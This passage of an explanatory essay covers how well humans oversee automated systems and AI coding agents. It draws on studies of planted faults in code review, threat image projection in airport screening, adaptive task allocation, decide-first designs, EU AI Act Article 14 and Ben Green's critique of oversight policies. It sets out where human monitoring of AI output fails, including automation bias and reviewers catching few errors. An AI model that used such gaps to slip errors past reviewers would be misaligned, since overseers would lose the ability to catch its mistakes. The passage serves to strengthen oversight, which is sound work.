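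| Share of real faults that testers catch | Real faults in total | Real faults remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, as for the planted ones | 50 | 20 |
| 30% | 100 | 70 |
| 10% | 300 | 270 |

Differences this large are realistic. Dissanayake and colleagues' participants resolved 75% of the refund defects but 8% of those in the class times. If a team planted 20 faults like the refund defects, its reviewers would find about 15. If the real faults were like those in the class times and the reviewers found four, the formula would give a total of about five real faults when there were about 48.

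Planted faults aren't always too easy to detect. *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?* (Andrews, 2005) compared artificial faults with real ones in programs that had large sets of tests. The small automatic changes used in mutation testing gave trustworthy results, while faults planted by hand seemed harder to detect than real ones. But the comparison measured what tests detect, and a person reading code may find a plus turned into a minus much easier to spot than a wrong assumption about the length of a month.

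The worst gap is that a company can't plant faults that nobody there has thought of. Someone who doesn't realise that month lengths matter can't plant a fault about February. Past incidents are probably the best source of faults to plant, because they are real mistakes that reviewers missed, but they leave out mistakes that nobody has discovered yet.

### Planted threats in airport screening

Airports have far more experience of testing people this way than software companies do. Many use threat image projection, which adds a prerecorded X-ray image of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray of a passenger's bag, usually for 1% to 4% of bags. A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether it added one. If it did, the screener checks the X-ray again with the added image removed; otherwise, staff investigate the bag. The European Union requires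 extra training for screeners who detect less than a set share of the added images.

Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, tested whether these scores separate better screeners from worse ones. They used four years of records from a European airport, covering 728 screeners and about 1.2 million planted images, and the results of 1,184 covert tests in which people tried to get real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on planted images had almost one and a half times the odds of catching the real item.

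Hit rates on planted images also overstate every screener's ability to detect real threats. The screeners caught 79% of the items in covert tests and a higher share of the planted images. Buser and colleagues warn against expecting a screener who scores 90% on planted images to detect 90% of actual threats.

Part of the reason may be that some planted images look fake. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 professional screeners rated 600 of these images. About a third had visible flaws or showed an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These problems were much more common when the system had projected the threat onto loose items in a tray (65%) than onto a bag (8%). Screeners could learn to look for signs of a planted image instead of a weapon. Reviewers could do the same if planted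 faults were written in a different style from the agent's usual code.

Feedback can also mislead. A screener who raises an alarm and learns that the system added nothing may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe. Buser and colleagues therefore think airports still need covert tests. In software, a reviewer who reports a fault that wasn't planted has found a real one, and should be told so explicitly.

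### Do planted targets keep people alert?

Planting threats is also supposed to improve detection, by making targets less rare and giving screeners feedback. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research which found that detection rose at airports that adopted threat image projection, compared with airports that hadn't, and that screeners found the work more engaging. Screeners still tire, however. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre for aviation security, describes a study of checkpoint screeners in which the hit rate on planted images began to fall after ten minutes when the workload was high, then fell faster as the shift went on.

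Becker and colleagues tested planted targets in the laboratory. Students searched for a rare T or O among similar shapes. In one experiment with 81 students, four fifths of the planted targets were of one type. The hit rate rose from 70.5% to 78.9% for that type and from 66.9% to 69.9% for the other, though the second increase could be chance. In another experiment, the hit rate did not improve for a target that was never planted. Eye tracking suggested that the benefit differed because people looked first at shapes that resembled the targets they had seen most often.

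This is discouraging for code review. Planting misplaced minus signs would probably make reviewers better at noticing them, but no more likely to ask about February. Their scores would rise on the next round of planted minus signs, so the company would see an improvement that didn't extend to other faults.

Planted targets can also make people flag more items, whether or not those items contain a target. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, simulated mammography with students. In one arrangement, two people examined each image. In the other, one person examined each image and spent the time saved on planted targets, which raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44%. With the more realistic images, people in the second arrangement had a higher hit rate and a higher false alarm rate, but Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that they were better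 at telling tumours from harmless shapes.

False alarms were rare in Becker and colleagues' experiments, probably because a T is unmistakable once someone looks straight at it. A doubtful line of code, like a shadow on a mammogram, can remain ambiguous even on close inspection. A company that counts only the planted faults its reviewers catch, and not their false alarms, could therefore reward them for objecting to everything.

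The closest evidence on code comes from Dissanayake and colleagues' study, in which participants improved in the second round after seeing their first results. One participant who had failed a task they felt good about decided that "there might be a trap in the questions" and checked more thoroughly. A company would want planted faults to have this effect, but the second round came straight after the first, and nobody has tested whether such suspicion lasts through months of ordinary work.

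### Planting faults in real changes

Planting faults in software is riskier than planting images of bombs, because a planted fault can end up in the product. In 2020, researchers at the University of Minnesota tested reviewers of the Linux operating system by sending them deliberately faulty changes without warning. The researchers said they made sure none were merged. When the episode became widely known in 2021, a leading maintainer banned the university from contributing, and volunteers had to recheck many of its earlier changes.

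A company can avoid most of this by telling its reviewers that it plants faults, but not when, and by having a program block any planted change from merging. Airport screeners know that the system tests them, and their scores still predict how well they do against real threats. The company should tell reviewers the answer as soon as they give a verdict.

Planting enough faults is a harder problem. Buser and colleagues calculated how many planted images it takes to compare screeners reliably. It took an average of 214 images per screener for 80% of the variation in scores to reflect real differences between people, a recommended minimum if a score has consequences for the person. A code reviewer who reads 500 real changes and 15 planted ones a year would need about 14 years to see 214 planted ones.

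Planted faults are therefore much better for judging a team than for judging its members. Twenty such reviewers would see 300 planted faults in a year, enough to estimate the team's hit rate to within about six percentage points. If each fault takes an hour to prepare and 15 minutes to review, they would take 375 hours in total, compared with 2,500 hours of real review. An AI system could write the faults in less time, but it would tend to leave out those it can't recognise, which are the ones the company most needs a human reviewer to catch.

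### Giving the task back for ten minutes

Another way to keep people attentive is to return the automated task to them occasionally. Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy tested this in a flight simulator in *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems* (1996). The set-up resembled the 1993 experiment on complacency, with three half-hour sessions and an automated routine that monitored the engines. In the middle of the second session, one group took over the engine task for ten minutes. In a second group, only those who had been monitoring poorly took it over. The others left it automated throughout.

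All the groups were poor at detecting the routine's failures for the first 40 minutes. After the ten minutes of manual control, both groups that had used it detected significantly more failures than the people who had left the engines to the routine. Ten minutes is too short to rebuild a lost skill, so the benefit probably came from renewed attention. (Practising by hand to prevent skill decay is a separate reason for doing the same thing.)

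In the simulator, this took up a ninth of people's time with the automation. It could take up much more of a programmer's time. Suppose a change takes half an hour with an agent and four hours by hand. Ten changes with the agent take five hours. Doing one of the ten by hand raises the total to eight and a half hours, or 70% more. It would be quicker to work out a few correct results by hand, such as the refund for a February cancellation, before looking at what the agent's code returns.

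The second group's arrangement wastes less time because it gives manual work only to people who need it, but it requires knowing who is monitoring badly. The simulator recorded every missed failure. A software company would have to plant faults to learn who misses them, and it would need a great many per person.

Nobody appears to have tested periodic manual control on people who oversee coding agents. Hilburn noted in *Dynamic decision aiding* that the evidence for this kind of arrangement came mostly from control and monitoring tasks, in which people watch a continuous process. Reviewing a finished change is different, and writing code for ten minutes might not make anyone read the next change more carefully.

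### Deciding before the machine does

People can also state their own judgement before they see the machine's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested this in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). About 200 people chose healthier ingredients for meals with help from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. Some had to choose before seeing the AI's suggestion and could then revise their choice. Others had to wait for the suggestion or click to request it. Taken together, these designs made people less likely to accept wrong suggestions than when they saw the suggestion and an explanation straight away.

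However, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) notes that the designs that reduced overreliance most were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. A company that adopted one would have to stop its reviewers from typing meaningless text just to get past it.

Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged the risk that psychiatric patients would become violent. Three designs of this type failed to reduce the bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't much enjoy effortful thinking. In another study it cites, people were less likely to rely on wrong answers when they saw part of the AI's solution than when they saw no explanation, and least likely when they saw the complete solution. That result goes against the idea that withholding information makes people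 think.

*AI Watchdog* also describes five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than doing the task alone. For code, the effort of checking may matter more than whether the person decides first. A reviewer who would need an hour to confirm an agent's claim may well accept it unchecked, regardless of how the screen is arranged.

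None of these experiments involved reviewing an agent's code. A team that wanted to try the idea would do better to ask reviewers for a prediction that the code could prove wrong. Asking for an early "approve" or "reject" would probably achieve little, since most changes are sound and "approve" is usually right. A reviewer who writes "$15 for 14 days in February" before running the function will notice when it returns $16. The reviewer still has to think of February, so a prediction helps more with interpreting the evidence than with suspecting a fault.

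Recording a human reviewer's verdict before they see an AI reviewer's comments also lets a team see whether the person adds anything to the AI. If some of the changes contain planted faults, the team can check which faults each missed and how many both missed, instead of assuming that their misses are independent.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on that output. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

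Most of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but an amendment in force since July 27, 2026 postponed them, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring or credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law.

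Article 14 applies to the AI system in use and doesn't require anyone to review code that an AI system wrote. The refund function isn't an AI system, so Article 14 doesn't apply to it, whoever wrote it. A program that uses AI to rank job applicants would be covered even if people had written all of its code.

Article 14 calls for overseers to be aware of automation bias, but the experiments give little reason to think that awareness is enough. Skitka's lessons about the bias, for example, didn't help students notice the events that the aid missed. A company could train its staff about the bias, give them a stop button and still have overseers who catch hardly any of the system's errors. The article requires effective oversight, but it sets no hit rate and doesn't explicitly require anyone to measure one.

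### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies the use of algorithms in government, thinks rules like this can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Green examined 41 policies and found that they generally assume people can oversee algorithms, though the evidence suggests that people mostly can't. The policies also lend legitimacy to systems that governments perhaps shouldn't be using. An agency can answer criticism of a flawed algorithm by pointing to the official who has the final say, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Dissanayake and colleagues similarly argue that, with coding agents, leaving the final approval to the user isn't enough to establish meaningful human responsibility.

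One reply is that even a weak overseer is better than none. Suppose an AI system wrongly rejects 500 of every 10,000 claims for a benefit, and officials catch 40% of these mistakes. That spares 200 people, which is worthwhile if the agency would otherwise use the system with no oversight. But if the agency was allowed to use the system only because officials were supposed to catch its mistakes, the oversight rule is partly responsible for the 300 wrong rejections that remain.

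Green proposes requiring agencies to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it, and then to submit the plan to public review. Planted errors could supply some of that evidence. An agency that promised careful human review would have to publish the 40% figure, and if officials overturned right and wrong decisions equally often, anyone could see that their approval was no evidence that a decision was right. This would answer the part of Green's argument about false reassurance.

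A hit rate wouldn't settle whether 300 wrong rejections are acceptable, or whether a machine should decide these claims at all. It also counts only departures from the rules the agency has chosen. If those rules are unfair, officials could catch every planted error and still approve unfair decisions.

A published hit rate could also give the agency undeserved legitimacy. The agency benefits from a good score, and the easiest way to get one is to plant obvious errors. An outside body should therefore choose the errors, include some that earlier overseers missed, and publish examples along with the score. Even then, the score would be weak evidence of whether overseers would catch kinds of error that neither body had thought to plant.
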